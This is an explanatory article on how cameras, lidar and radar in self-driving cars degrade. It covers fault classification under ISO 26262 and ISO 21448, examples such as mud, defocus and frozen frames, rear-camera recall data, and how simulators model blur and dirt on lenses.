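# Degraded sensors in self-driving cars, from fault to repair

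## What do a self-driving car's sensors do, and what counts as a fault?

A self-driving car senses the road mainly with cameras, which record light; lidar, which measures distance with laser beams; and radar, which uses radio waves. Software turns their output into a model of the surrounding vehicles, people, lanes and signs, predicts what will move where, and steers and brakes. Engineers call this hardware and software an automated driving system (ADS) if it performs the whole driving task without human supervision in the conditions it was designed for. Driver assistance systems often use the same sensors, but a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible.

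The sensors work for years in rain, grit, frost and vibration. Even without an attack, they get dirty, drift out of focus or alignment, wear out and sometimes stop working. How much a defect matters depends on what the sensor measures and where in the sensing chain it starts.

### Cameras, lidar and radar

Light entering a camera first passes through outer glass, either the windscreen or the camera's own cover. The International Organization for Standardization's safety standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), gives the windscreen's optical properties as an example of something to evaluate for a camera. One or more lenses then focus the light. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, consider the lens the component that most affects image quality.

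The image sensor, a silicon chip behind the lens, has a grid of up to millions of light-sensitive cells. Each cell produces a charge proportional to the number of photons that hit it. The cells cannot tell colours apart, so a mosaic of tiny colour filters covers them. In the common Bayer pattern, every block of two by two cells has two green filters, one red and one blue. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) describe the next steps in *SoK*, a review of the camera pipeline. Circuits on the chip convert the charges to numbers, often line by line, and may correct defective pixels or merge several exposures to handle strong contrast. The chip sends the resulting data, often over a coaxial cable, to an image signal processor, which fills in the two missing colours at each pixel from the neighbouring ones, reduces noise, corrects colour and tone, and may resize or compress the picture. The perception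 software, nowadays mostly neural networks, then looks for pedestrians and traffic lights.

Software also sends commands back along this chain, using each finished picture to set the exposure for the next, so a corrupted frame can spoil the one after it. Ceccarelli and Secci sort camera failures by whether they leave an altered image or no image. A missing image is easier to check for than an altered one, which still arrives on time and in the right format.

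Cameras provide the finest detail and the only colour. They depend heavily on lighting, and a single camera yields distance only by estimation.

Lidar measures distance directly. In the usual design, a laser fires a short pulse and a detector times the echo. The distance is *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the round-trip time, so an echo from 250 metres away returns after about 1.7 microseconds. Millions of these measurements each second form a "point cloud", a three-dimensional picture of the scene. *Coherent lidar for ride-hailing autonomous vehicles*, by Piggott, Jiang and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo (2025), gives the specifications car makers typically request for a long-range driver-assistance lidar. The unit should detect a target 250 metres away that reflects only 5% of the light, across a field of view 120° wide and 25° high, with a resolution of 0.05°.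 At that range, this resolution puts neighbouring points about 22 centimetres apart.

Fog, rain, snow and road spray interfere with lidar by sending back echoes of their own. The beam may hit a plume of spray and then the car behind it, and the system has to keep both echoes. Multiple echoes are a particular problem for coherent lidar, a newer type that also measures speed. Its laser frequency sweeps up and then down at a rate *μ*, and the receiver mixes each echo with the outgoing light, which gives one beat frequency per sweep, *f*₁ and *f*₂. The range is *c*(*f*₁ + *f*₂)/4*μ* and the speed along the beam is *λ*(*f*₁ − *f*₂)/4, where *λ* is the laser's wavelength. Two echoes produce two beat frequencies in each sweep, and the basic scheme cannot match the frequencies from the two sweeps, so designers need extra sweeps or a more elaborate signal. Lidar also has trouble with dark, wet surfaces.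 Piggott and colleagues note that a wet dark car may look dimmer than a matt surface that reflects 1% of the light. Lidar also cannot distinguish a red traffic light from a green one.

Car radar operates at around 77 to 79 gigahertz, usually sending "chirps", short signals whose frequency rises steadily. *RadarXFormer* (2026) describes how range, speed and angle are calculated from the echoes. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, gives the range when applied within one chirp and the speed when applied across many. Comparing the signal between antennas gives the angle. Traditional car radars have their antennas in a horizontal row and cannot resolve height, which makes it hard to tell an overhead sign from a stopped car. Newer "4D" units measure height as well as range, horizontal angle and speed.

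Radar works in the dark, copes with most bad weather and measures speed directly, but its picture is coarse. According to *3D Object Reconstruction with mmWave Radars* (2025), its angular resolution can be 100 times lower horizontally and 2,000 times lower vertically than that of cameras and lidar. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, find that returns remain sparse even in 4D units, that reflections off several surfaces can produce false targets, and that rain and snow can still affect radar. The speed reading also covers only motion towards or away from the sensor, so it is close to zero for a pedestrian crossing straight ahead.

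The three sensors have different weak points, so designers usually combine their data, a method called sensor fusion. This helps less when one cause, such as road spray, affects all three at once.

### Fault, error and failure

ISO 26262, the main standard on malfunctioning electronics in road vehicles, distinguishes faults from failures, though the two words mean much the same in everyday speech. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of what goes wrong in outward-facing sensors, gives the definitions from the standard's 2018 edition. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part or system to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour because a fault has taken effect.

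Suppose a connector on the camera's cable works loose. The loose connector is the fault, the garbled pixel values it causes are the error, and the failure is the loss of usable pictures. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), the guide to the standard, explains that a component's failure is a fault for the larger system. So the camera's failure is a fault in the ADS and may cause the ADS to miss a cyclist. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on the surroundings, since the same lapse harms nobody on an empty road.

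ISO 26262 deals with hazards from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction. It leaves out their normal performance, which is a large omission for a self-driving car, because a clean, working camera can face a low sun and record little but glare. ISO 21448 covers this kind of danger, which comes from the limits of a system that works as built. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) illustrates it with the camera example and with the phantom objects that radar can report. In the standard's terms, the camera has a "performance insufficiency" and the low sun is the "triggering condition". A gap in the requirements, such as leaving out low sun, is an "insufficiency of specification". *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes a chain much like the one in ISO 26262: the triggering condition activates the insufficiency, a component gives a wrong output (an object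 detector misses an obstacle, for example), and the vehicle may then behave dangerously.

Mud on a lens does not fit neatly under either ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. Ceccarelli and Secci list dirt as a camera failure, alongside broken lenses and dead pixels. Possenti and colleagues class contamination as environmental, and so under ISO 21448, because its cause lies outside the camera. Both classifications are reasonable. Mud comes from outside, but unlike glare, which ends when the car turns a corner, it stays until something removes it, much as a broken part does. If it stays because the lens washer's pump has failed, an electrical malfunction has contributed to the hazard and ISO 26262 clearly applies. If nobody thought to specify a washer, the mud exposes an insufficiency of specification, which ISO 21448 covers.

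ISO acknowledges that the two standards overlap. Its overview of hazards lists the effects of weather under both, and it accepts that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, which stem from design or specification. Sensor noise, like mud, is hard to classify. *When and How Severely* (2026), a paper on AI models that plan a car's path, treats it as a triggering condition under ISO 21448, but Possenti and colleagues attribute some lidar noise to a deteriorating photodetector, which is a hardware fault. The boundary may also change, because ISO has marked the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 for revision, and a working draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* is to replace the 2018 text.

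The label affects what engineers do next. Under ISO 26262 they focus on failure rates and safety mechanisms inside the system, while under ISO 21448 they focus on finding and testing difficult situations on the road. A muddy lens probably needs both approaches. The label makes little difference while the car is moving, because the software must handle the bad image before anyone has established the cause. Possenti and colleagues therefore follow the common practice in perception research and use "fault" broadly, to mean any internal defect or outside condition that corrupts a sensor's output.

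Faults also differ in how long they last. A permanent fault, such as a dead pixel, stays until someone removes or repairs it. A transient fault occurs once and disappears, as when electrical interference scrambles a single frame. An intermittent fault comes and goes. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary that draws on ISO 26262, notes that intermittent faults can occur when a component is close to breaking down. They complicate repair because the camera may work perfectly by the time a technician looks at it. Mud is again hard to classify, because it lasts like a permanent fault but rain may wash it off.

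### With and without a driver

ISO 26262 rates a hazard partly by its "controllability", meaning whether the people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time. In a car with driver assistance, the driver can sometimes do this. For example, if the camera fogs up, the system sounds a warning and switches itself off, and the driver steers. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary from a maker of engineering software, includes switched-off modes among its examples of a "safe state".

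This arrangement works only if the driver is paying attention. ISO lists inattention while using driver assistance as a hazard in its own right. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe an investigation into at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, which injured 15 people and killed one. They attribute the eventual recall to a combination of two weaknesses: the system's use was not limited to suitable conditions, and it did too little to keep drivers watching the road. These crashes were not cases of dirty or broken sensors, but the car would rely on the same human backup after a sensor fault.

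Switching off at speed is not a safe state for a driverless car, because nobody is there to take the wheel. Koopman and Widen call controllability "potentially problematic" as a measure for such vehicles. They also argue that the system itself must enforce limits that engineers used to leave to human judgement. These limits define its operational design domain (ODD), which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to drive. A driverless car should not start a trip outside its ODD, and it needs an acceptably safe response if conditions change without warning and put it outside the ODD. A failing sensor can have a similar effect, since a car that can handle a motorway at night with all its cameras may be unfit to do so when one isn't working.

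The fallback is whatever the system or a human does once the system can no longer drive as designed. It often ends in a minimal risk condition (MRC), a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The term in the United Nations rules of 2026 is "mitigated risk condition". Alternatively, the car can keep driving in a degraded mode, with tighter limits such as a lower speed or fewer permitted roads.

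Stopping also carries risks. Koopman and Widen report that emergency responders in San Francisco counted at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their operations, a count that later rose to 74. They observe that this often happens without dangerous driving, for example when a car stops in a situation it cannot handle and holds up an emergency vehicle.

### From onset to return to service

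When slush from a lorry splashes onto a driverless taxi's front camera, that moment is the onset of the fault. Detection happens when the system registers that the image has degraded, which might be a second later, an hour later or never. Until then the car drives at its normal speed on poor data, and at 50 kilometres an hour it covers about 14 metres every second. Once it detects the fault, the system might respond by washing the lens, giving the camera's data less weight, slowing the car or asking a remote operator for help. The car then continues in a degraded mode or stops in a minimal risk condition (MRC). Repair may mean wiping the lens with a cloth or fitting a new camera, which technicians then have to calibrate. The car returns to service when a person or software clears it to drive without the extra limits again.

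Real cases do not always complete this sequence. The slush may slide off before the system detects anything, and an intermittent fault can send a car through the whole sequence several times, with no fault found at the inspection after each round.

Researchers can study sensor faults without waiting for them to occur naturally by using fault injection, which means adding a fault to a running system, simulated or real, and observing how it responds. It matters whether the test is open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the system receives recorded data, and its outputs do not change what it receives next. In a closed-loop test, the outputs move the car and so affect the next image. Ceccarelli and Secci ran both kinds of test. They altered images from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives, and measured how well six object detectors still found their targets. They also injected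 failures into the front camera of a simulated self-driving car.

The two kinds of test can disagree. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame loses points in an open-loop test, but a moving car may detect the pedestrian in the next frame and brake in time. Conversely, a steering error that looks small in an open-loop test can grow when the car is driving, because it gives the car a slightly worse view, which leads to a larger error. Recordings are of little use for testing the steps after a fault is detected. They can show whether software would have recognised the slush on the lens, but not whether slowing down would have prevented a crash, because the car in the recording never slowed down.

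## Which sensor faults happen without an attacker?

Different faults can have the same effect on an image. Fogged glass and a slipped lens both blur it, but fog may clear by itself, while a slipped lens has to be repaired in a workshop. Possenti and colleagues therefore classify faults by root cause. Most earlier reviews grouped faults by sensor or by the danger to the car, which made it hard to see the causes that cameras, lidar and radar share.

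### Five origins

Hardware faults are breakage, ageing and electrical malfunctions inside the sensor. Environmental faults come from outside it, such as mud, fog and glare. Calibration faults are errors in the numbers that describe how a sensor forms its picture and where it points. Software faults arise in the sensor's built-in programs, before any AI model receives the data. The fifth group, "synergistic" faults, consists of combinations of faults. For example, a cracked lens may let in moisture, and the crack and droplets then both scatter light.

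Knowing the origin of a fault helps engineers choose a safety analysis and a way to monitor the sensor. Hardware, calibration and software faults fall mainly under ISO 26262, environmental faults under ISO 21448, and combinations under both. Comparing sensors can expose a calibration fault, but to detect many software faults, engineers need to check the timing and order of the frames.

Classifying faults by root cause can put the same phenomenon in two categories. Heat, for example, causes a hardware fault when it warps a housing and a calibration fault when it slowly shifts a sensor's measurements. Engineers can also disagree about where the chain of causes starts, as with mud on a lens. Possenti and colleagues list water inside the housing as environmental, even if poor drainage let it in.

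The scheme is a good list of what can go wrong, but it has other limits. Its combinations come from pairing single faults on paper rather than from cases collected on the road. It includes no frequencies, and the severity levels in its accompanying fault injection toolkit have not been calibrated against measurements of damaged sensors.

### Blurred images

A well-focused camera gathers the light from a distant point onto roughly one pixel. The lens spreads that light into a pattern called the point spread function (PSF), and a wider pattern means a blurrier image.

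Defocus spreads the light from each point in every direction. The lens must stay within a few micrometres of the right distance from the image sensor. Heat expands the housing and changes how strongly the lens bends light, so the sharpest image forms slightly in front of the sensor or behind it. A hard jolt can shift the lens with the same result. In simple geometry, the light from a distant point then covers a disc whose diameter is the shift divided by the lens's f-number (its focal length divided by the width of its opening). With an f-number of 1.6, a shift of 10 micrometres produces a disc about 6 micrometres across, or two 3-micrometre pixels. The blur affects distant objects first because they cover only a few pixels.

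Blur from heat may fade as the camera cools, but a displaced lens stays out of place. Ceccarelli and Secci describe a more extreme case, in which heat evaporates the lubricant in a focusing or zoom mechanism, though many car cameras have a fixed lens and no such mechanism. The researchers left heat out of their image experiments because it has no single characteristic effect, so their work leaves open how much a hot car camera blurs.

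Vibration smears the image along the direction of the shake, and the smear gets longer the further the camera turns during the exposure. Possenti and colleagues take their examples from Boreas, a public set of driving recordings. Its camera covers 81° with 2,448 pixels, or about 0.033° per pixel. If a loose bracket let that camera swing at 10° per second, a 10-millisecond exposure would smear each point across three pixels. Cameras need longer exposures at night, so the same loose bracket causes more blur then. The blur also varies from frame to frame and may vanish on a smooth road.

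### Dirt, water and cracks

Fouling, which research papers often call soiling, is dirt, water, ice, insects or film on a sensor's outer surface. A camera focused on the road cannot also focus on its own cover glass, so a splash of mud appears as a blurry dark patch, which may stay for days. Raindrops bend light and leave small distorted spots in the picture. Each drop runs off within seconds, but new ones keep landing. A thin film of salt or dried washer fluid builds up slowly and lowers the contrast of the whole picture. The film may be almost invisible until a low sun or an oncoming headlight turns it into a bright haze.

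Condensation can form on the lens when the outside temperature drops sharply. It creates halos around lights and blurs the image until the glass is warm and dry again. Moisture inside the housing is more serious, because no wiper can reach it and it can disable the electronics. Ice can cover the lens completely and break the materials around it.

Dirt can also settle behind the outer lens. Ceccarelli and Secci note that removing it takes longer than cleaning the outside and sometimes requires a specialist. Dust on the image sensor casts small, mostly circular shadows, which show up against light areas such as the sky. This dust can get in when a technician opens the camera for maintenance, including to repair another fault.

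Repeated jolts or gravel from another vehicle's tyres can crack a camera's glass. A scratch appears as a line in the image, while a deeper break bends light into a more complicated pattern. The damage is permanent, but its appearance may change with the sun's position.

### Pixels, colour and aim

A dead pixel stops responding to light and leaves a dark or bright dot in the same place in every frame. The dot may discolour the pixels around it when the image signal processor fills in the missing colours. A single dead pixel seldom matters, but many can hide detail.

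Banding covers the image with parallel lines, most visibly in dark areas. It starts in the image sensor, where rows or columns of pixels often share circuits. A damaged circuit causes permanent lines, while electrical interference may cause lines that come and go. A lidar's laser can also burn bright lines into a camera's image sensor, though Ceccarelli and Secci consider this very rare.

Exposure faults range from a slightly dim picture to one that is entirely black or white. They can be caused by a stuck shutter or iris in a camera with moving parts, or by a wrong command in one that sets its exposure electronically. Strong light reflecting between the lenses causes flare, a row of coloured spots that disappears when the car turns away from the sun.

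Wrong colours can come from a failed colour filter, a bad white-balance setting or a processor that skips a step. If the processor does not fill in the missing colours, the picture looks pixelated and greenish, because half the sensor's cells have green filters. Most of these faults leave the outlines of cars and people intact, but red and green traffic lights may become harder to tell apart.

A misaligned camera can produce a flawless image while pointing in the wrong direction. If it points half a degree further left than the software is configured for, the software will misplace an object 100 metres away by about 87 centimetres, which may be enough to assign a car to the wrong lane. Vibration and ageing cause gradual misalignment, while a knock or a careless repair causes it at once. Possenti and colleagues consider gradual misalignment especially dangerous because the system keeps running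 as the sensors' readings slowly diverge.

### Late, frozen and missing frames

Some faults leave the image intact but disrupt its timing. A processing delay or a wrong timestamp makes an old frame look current. Possenti and colleagues simulate camera delays of 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 1.4 to 11 metres during such a delay.

Lost data can remove part of a frame, such as the lower half, or all of it. These faults often last a moment and then recur. In a freeze, the system keeps receiving the last good picture. Ceccarelli and Secci say one possible cause is a processor that stalls while correcting the distortion of a wide-angle lens. A crash in the driver program, which passes on the sensor's data, can also stop new frames until something restarts the program.

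A camera can black out completely for many reasons, including a loose connector, an electrical overload, a failed image processor and water in the circuits. A restart may fix a software crash within seconds, but a water-damaged camera usually needs replacing.

### Lidar and radar faults

A lidar's laser weakens with age. For a surface wide enough to catch the whole beam, the strength of the echo falls with the square of the distance, so the maximum range varies with the square root of the laser's power. A lidar that could detect such a surface at 250 metres would detect it only up to about 177 metres after losing half its laser power, if nothing else changed. Poor cooling can also weaken the laser, and an ageing detector may miss faint echoes or report points where nothing exists.

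Many lidars sweep their beams with moving parts, which wear out. A worn scanner covers a narrower area, turns more slowly or leaves wider gaps between points. Possenti and colleagues expect rotating units to wear more than those that steer the beam with tiny mirrors on a chip. Vibration can loosen connectors or shift a mirror, and failing timing circuits can drop whole frames.

Mud on the lidar's window leaves a blind patch in a fixed direction. A thin film is harder to spot. If the light leaves and returns through the same film, it loses strength twice, so a film that passes 70% of the light each way leaves 49% of the echo. A wet road or a very dark object can also return too little light, so missing points do not prove that the window is dirty.

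Radar sends and receives its signal through a plastic cover called a radome. Water, ice and mud on the radome weaken the signal and can change how the antenna works. The echo from a small object weakens with the fourth power of distance, so losing half the received power cuts the maximum detection range by about 16%. As the signal weakens, the radar stops detecting pedestrians and other weak reflectors before it stops detecting lorries.

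A radar's amplifier, which boosts the faint returning signal, can lose strength, and parts of the antenna can fail, which makes angle measurements less accurate. Evidence on these faults is thin, and the work that Possenti and colleagues cite for both is a model of an airborne radar. Misalignment is better documented in cars. A radar that points 1° to one side consistently misplaces an object 100 metres ahead by about 1.7 metres. Temperature changes can also shift a radar's calibration.

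### One cause, several sensors

In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several sensors together. Spray from a lorry can coat the camera, the lidar window and the radar cover at once. Sensors may also share a power supply, a clock or a mounting frame, so one lost connection or hard knock can affect them all. Common-cause failures differ from the combinations in the taxonomy, in which several causes interact, sometimes within a single sensor.

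Sensors fail together more often when their faults share a cause. Suppose a camera and a lidar each cannot see 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are blind 0.01% of the time, or about one minute in a week of continuous driving. If the same spray causes every failure, both are blind 1% of the time, or about 100 minutes a week.

Using different kinds of sensors helps in some conditions. A low sun can blind a camera while radar still measures distance. Even spray rarely affects cameras, lidar and radar equally, since a layer that blocks light may let some radio waves through. Possenti and colleagues are more worried about faults that sensor fusion cannot easily discount. Late data are already corrupt when fusion begins. A misaligned sensor still appears healthy when checked alone, and giving it less weight does not remove the error. A worn lidar scanner in fog produces shifting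 gaps that resemble ordinary changes in the scene.

### Comparing the faults

No single experiment has ranked all these faults on one scale. The comparison below is a judgement based on their physical causes, except where a source is cited.

| Fault | How common | Likely harm | Ease of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops, mud or ice on a camera | Routine in bad weather | Depends on the area covered | Easy for a large patch, hard for a thin film |
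| Slight defocus or motion blur | Unknown | Loss of distant objects first | Hard |
| Cracked or scratched glass | Unknown | Small for a scratch, greater if light scatters | Moderate, as the pattern stays in place |
| A few dead pixels | Likely to increase with age | Usually small | Easy |
| Bright lines from a lidar's laser | Very rare, according to Ceccarelli and Secci | Depends on the number of lines | Easy |
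| Wrong exposure or colour | Unknown | Severe at the extremes | Easy at the extremes |
| Misaligned camera, lidar or radar | Unknown | Objects in the wrong place, especially far away | Hard if gradual |
| Late or frozen frames | Unknown | Severe in traffic | Hard without checks on timing and motion |
| Camera blackout | Documented in recalls of rear cameras | Severe where no other sensor covers the view | Easy |
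| Weak lidar laser or radar amplifier | Unknown | Shorter range | Hard at first |
| Fouled lidar window or radome | Routine in bad weather | Blind patch or shorter range | Moderate |

Sensor faults that do more harm are often easier to notice. A black image shows no cars or pedestrians, but software can easily detect that the camera is unreliable. The car can then rely on other sensors, slow down or stop.

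A frozen image is hard to detect because it has normal brightness, sharp edges and believable objects. If the image freezes on an empty crossing and a pedestrian steps out one second later, the software may still treat the crossing as clear, even though the car is now much closer. A freeze is even harder to detect at a red light, where a healthy camera may also produce nearly identical frames for half a minute.

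Slight blur is also deceptive because large, nearby vehicles remain visible, so the camera appears to work, while a distant cyclist fades into the background. Human inspection is a poor guide to how well the software can detect objects. In Ceccarelli and Secci's experiments, detection suffered badly at a level of blur that still let people make out the vehicles. When the software detects nothing, it may treat the road as empty.

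A black image is safer than a blurred one only if the car detects the fault and can respond safely. If the software ignores the missing frames, or if the dead camera was the only sensor covering one side of the car, a blurred picture would have been more useful.

### What the field data show

Engineers normally rank faults by multiplying likelihood by harm, or by a similar method. Ceccarelli and Secci tried this for camera faults but could not give credible risk ratings because they lacked reference data. Public driving datasets do not supply that data. According to Possenti and colleagues, the datasets that cover difficult conditions concentrate on weather and contain few hardware, calibration or software faults.

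In October 2026 Jaguar Land Rover recalled 93,997 Range Rovers in the United States because water could damage their rear cameras. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, said the cause was too few drain holes, according to KSL's *Jaguar to recall about 94,000 US vehicles over rearview camera issue*. Water collects in the tailgate trim around the camera, and the driver may eventually see a distorted picture or none. Dealers will drill more holes and replace damaged cameras.

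Hassan (2026), in *The Tiny Flaw Behind Land Rover's Huge 90,000 Vehicle Recall In October*, reports that unusually high rates of camera replacement in the United States and Canada led to the discovery. The company opened an investigation on 31 July, and on 6 October its supplier reported water damage in most of the returned cameras it had examined. The company estimates that every recalled vehicle has the drainage flaw, whether or not its camera has failed.

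Potter reports in *Nearly 94,000 Range Rovers Recalled Over Rearview Camera Failures* that the company had received 2,295 related claims and field reports since August 2022, equal to about 2.4% of the recalled vehicles. This is not an annual failure rate, because the vehicles ranged from a few months to five years old. The share of cameras that eventually fail may also differ from 2.4%, since one vehicle may have generated several reports, some owners may never have reported a bad picture, and newer cameras may fail later.

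A smaller recall in July 2026 covered 15,535 Land Rover Discovery vehicles with a similar drainage problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V458* (2026), which contains the company's own account, lists 100 claims and field reports in under five years, equivalent to 0.6% of the vehicles, and no known accidents or injuries. The cause was hard to find because customers' descriptions showed no pattern and the supplier found no identifiable defect in the returned cameras. Engineers found the problem only when they studied the camera in place on the car, where heavy rain could pool around it.

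Two earlier recalls show how long faulty cameras can stay on the road. Jaguar Land Rover's *Safety Recall N946*, for water in the rear cameras of 11,961 Range Rovers, called for a new camera and a calibration, about 0.9 hours of work. Owners began to receive notices in April 2025, and a year later dealers had repaired 8,656 vehicles, or 72% (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 24V947*, 2026). In a January 2024 recall of 58,729 vehicles, dealers had repaired 48,719, or 83%, by the end of 2025 (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 24V023*, 2026). A robotaxi company can withdraw its own cars much faster than a manufacturer can reach private owners, so these delays do not apply directly to robotaxis.

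The recall records also include causes other than water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V017* (2026) describes damaged wiring in the boot of some Jaguar XE cars, which could cut off the rear camera's picture temporarily or permanently. Potter also mentions rear-camera recalls by Rivian and Volkswagen in 2026.

All these cameras serve human drivers, who can turn round or check a mirror. Their position matters too, because a tailgate collects water differently from a roof or windscreen. Recalls are also a biased sample of faults. US law has required rear cameras on all new passenger vehicles since May 2018, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to track their failures. Mud on a lens doesn't lead to a recall, however often it happens, unless it reveals a defect in the car.

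California has offered another source, the annual disengagement reports from companies testing autonomous vehicles. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement to include switching off the autonomous mode either after a technical failure or because safe operation required it. Test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test miles* (2026). Dividing all disengagements by those miles would not give a rate of sensor faults, because a cautious driver might take over from a car whose sensors all work.

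California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) came to see the reports as a poor measure of safety. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, it criticized the overreporting of routine deactivations unrelated to safety. It adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*). Companies must now report system failures, which the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* defines as malfunctions or degradations that prevent the system from driving reliably. For test drives, they must report a failure only if it causes the driver to take over.

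This definition fits sensor faults better but will still miss many of them. A blurred camera does not prompt a takeover if nobody notices it, and neither does mud that the car washes off in time. Counts of system failures also group bad lenses with crashed computers unless the company identifies the cause.

Operators could more easily measure these rates by counting each lens wash, sensor replacement and recalibration, then dividing by the miles or hours driven. Neither the taxonomy nor the recall filings contain such rates for a robotaxi fleet. There is even less evidence on lidar and radar faults, since all the recalls described here concern cameras.

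## How can a simulator imitate a blurred, dirty or dead camera?

Public recordings contain few real sensor faults, so researchers usually create their own. They take a good image from a recorded drive or a simulator and alter it with a mathematical model of the fault. The simplest models need only a few lines of code, but it is harder to choose realistic parameter values, and harder still to check the result against a camera that really is dirty or out of focus.

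### Blur

To blur an image, a program replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The lens's point spread function (PSF) supplies the weights. Mathematicians call this operation convolution:

*B*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *K*(*u*, *v*) · *I*(*x* − *u*, *y* − *v*)

Here *I* is the sharp image, *B* is the blurred one and *K* is the PSF. The sum runs over every offset (*u*, *v*) that the PSF covers. The PSF's weights add up to 1, so the blur spreads light without adding or removing any.

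In a camera with a 6-millimetre lens, an f-number of 1.6 and pixels 3 micrometres wide, a 10-micrometre slip of the lens spreads a distant point over a disc about two pixels wide. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 100 metres away forms an image 6 × 0.5/100 = 0.03 millimetres wide, or 10 pixels, so the blur softens the outline but leaves the figure recognisable. A pole 5 centimetres wide at the same distance covers only one pixel and loses nearly half its contrast. If the lens slips by 50 micrometres, the disc is about as wide as the pedestrian's image, and the pedestrian fades into the background.

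The blur also depends on which way the lens slips. This lens focuses an object 3.6 metres away about 10 micrometres further back than it focuses the horizon. If it slips 10 micrometres away from the image sensor, objects at 3.6 metres become sharp and distant ones blur. If it slips the same amount towards the sensor, everything blurs, and nearby objects blur most. Reproducing either case requires a different PSF for each distance rather than one for the whole picture. A simulator can do this because it stores the distance to everything it draws.

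Motion blur needs a PSF shaped like a streak. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a toolkit for testing software that maps its surroundings while moving, calculates the streak from the car's speed and the exposure time. It assumes that the camera moves straight ahead through a static scene and records all its pixels at once. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 14 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure. With the 6-millimetre lens, a post 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side smears across about 8 pixels, while one 100 metres ahead smears across less than a tenth of a pixel. The speed formula can't imitate vibration from a loose bracket, because vibration turns the camera and smears near and far objects alike.

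Even an undamaged lens blurs some parts of the picture more than others. Jakab, Barthel and colleagues (2025), in *SOLAS*, calculated the PSFs of a simple two-element lens by ray tracing, which follows individual rays through each glass surface. They divided simulated fisheye images into a grid and convolved each cell with the PSF for that part of the picture. A grid of 32 by 24 PSFs gave smoother transitions than one of 8 by 6. They then measured the finest detail that kept half its contrast. Near the edge of the picture, this fell by 0.086 cycles per pixel from about 0.2. The centre stayed as sharp as before, whereas a uniform blur would have softened it too.

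Jakab and colleagues modelled an intact lens, but an engineer could use the same method to simulate a fault by moving or tilting one glass element in the program and tracing the rays again. This requires the lens design, which manufacturers often keep secret. *Ray-transfer functions for camera simulation of 3D scenes with hidden lens design* (2022) describes a function that can replace the undisclosed lens in the simulation. *A system for generating complex physically accurate sensor images for automotive applications* (2019) describes a more thorough approach, in which the program sends rays from each point on the image sensor through the lens and into the three-dimensional scene. The program thus calculates blur at every distance from the optics, but this takes much more computation than applying a filter.

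### Dirt on the glass

Dirt blocks some of the light from the scene and scatters other light into the lens. Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, trace the flaws in pictures from dirty lenses to these two effects. A simple model combines them with a transparency mask *m*, which runs from 0 for clean glass to 1 for opaque dirt:

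*F* = (1 − *m*) · *B* + *m* · *D*

*F* is the fouled image, *B* is the scene blurred by the dirt, and *D* is the dirt's colour. If *m* is 0.7, the road has a brightness of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the mud has a brightness of 60, the result is 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 60 = 78. A pedestrian who was 40 levels darker than the road is now only 12 levels darker, because the mask multiplies all contrast by 1 − *m*.

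*D* depends on the light that falls on the dirt. If a low sun raises *D* from 60 to 220, the same patch of road appears at 190. A simulator that gives mud one fixed colour will not reproduce this glare, which is the main danger from a thin film.

The mask also needs soft edges, because dirt on the cover is out of focus. Light from a distant point arrives as a parallel beam as wide as the lens's aperture, the opening that admits light. The 6-millimetre lens at f/1.6 has an aperture 6/1.6 = 3.75 millimetres wide, so a speck 1 millimetre across blocks (1/3.75)², or about 7%, of the light from any one direction.

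Beams from many neighbouring directions cross the same speck, so its shadow is faint but wide. If the glass is 10 millimetres in front of the aperture, the shadow is about 950 pixels across and dims the image by at most 7%. A splash of mud 5 millimetres across can block the whole beam, leaving an opaque core about 250 pixels wide with a broad, blurred border.

Eigen (2013) notes in *Restoring an Image* that the classic way to remove an obstruction is to place the camera right up against the glass, which defocuses the obstruction until it is invisible. If the speck is 100 millimetres from the aperture instead of 10, it still blocks 7% of the light, but its shadow is only about 95 pixels wide and much easier to see.

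Aperture size matters even more. A fisheye parking camera with a 1-millimetre lens at f/2 has an aperture of half a millimetre, so the 1-millimetre speck can cover it completely. Mud on such a camera looks darker and has sharper edges, so a mask copied from a parking camera may be wrong for a long-range front camera.

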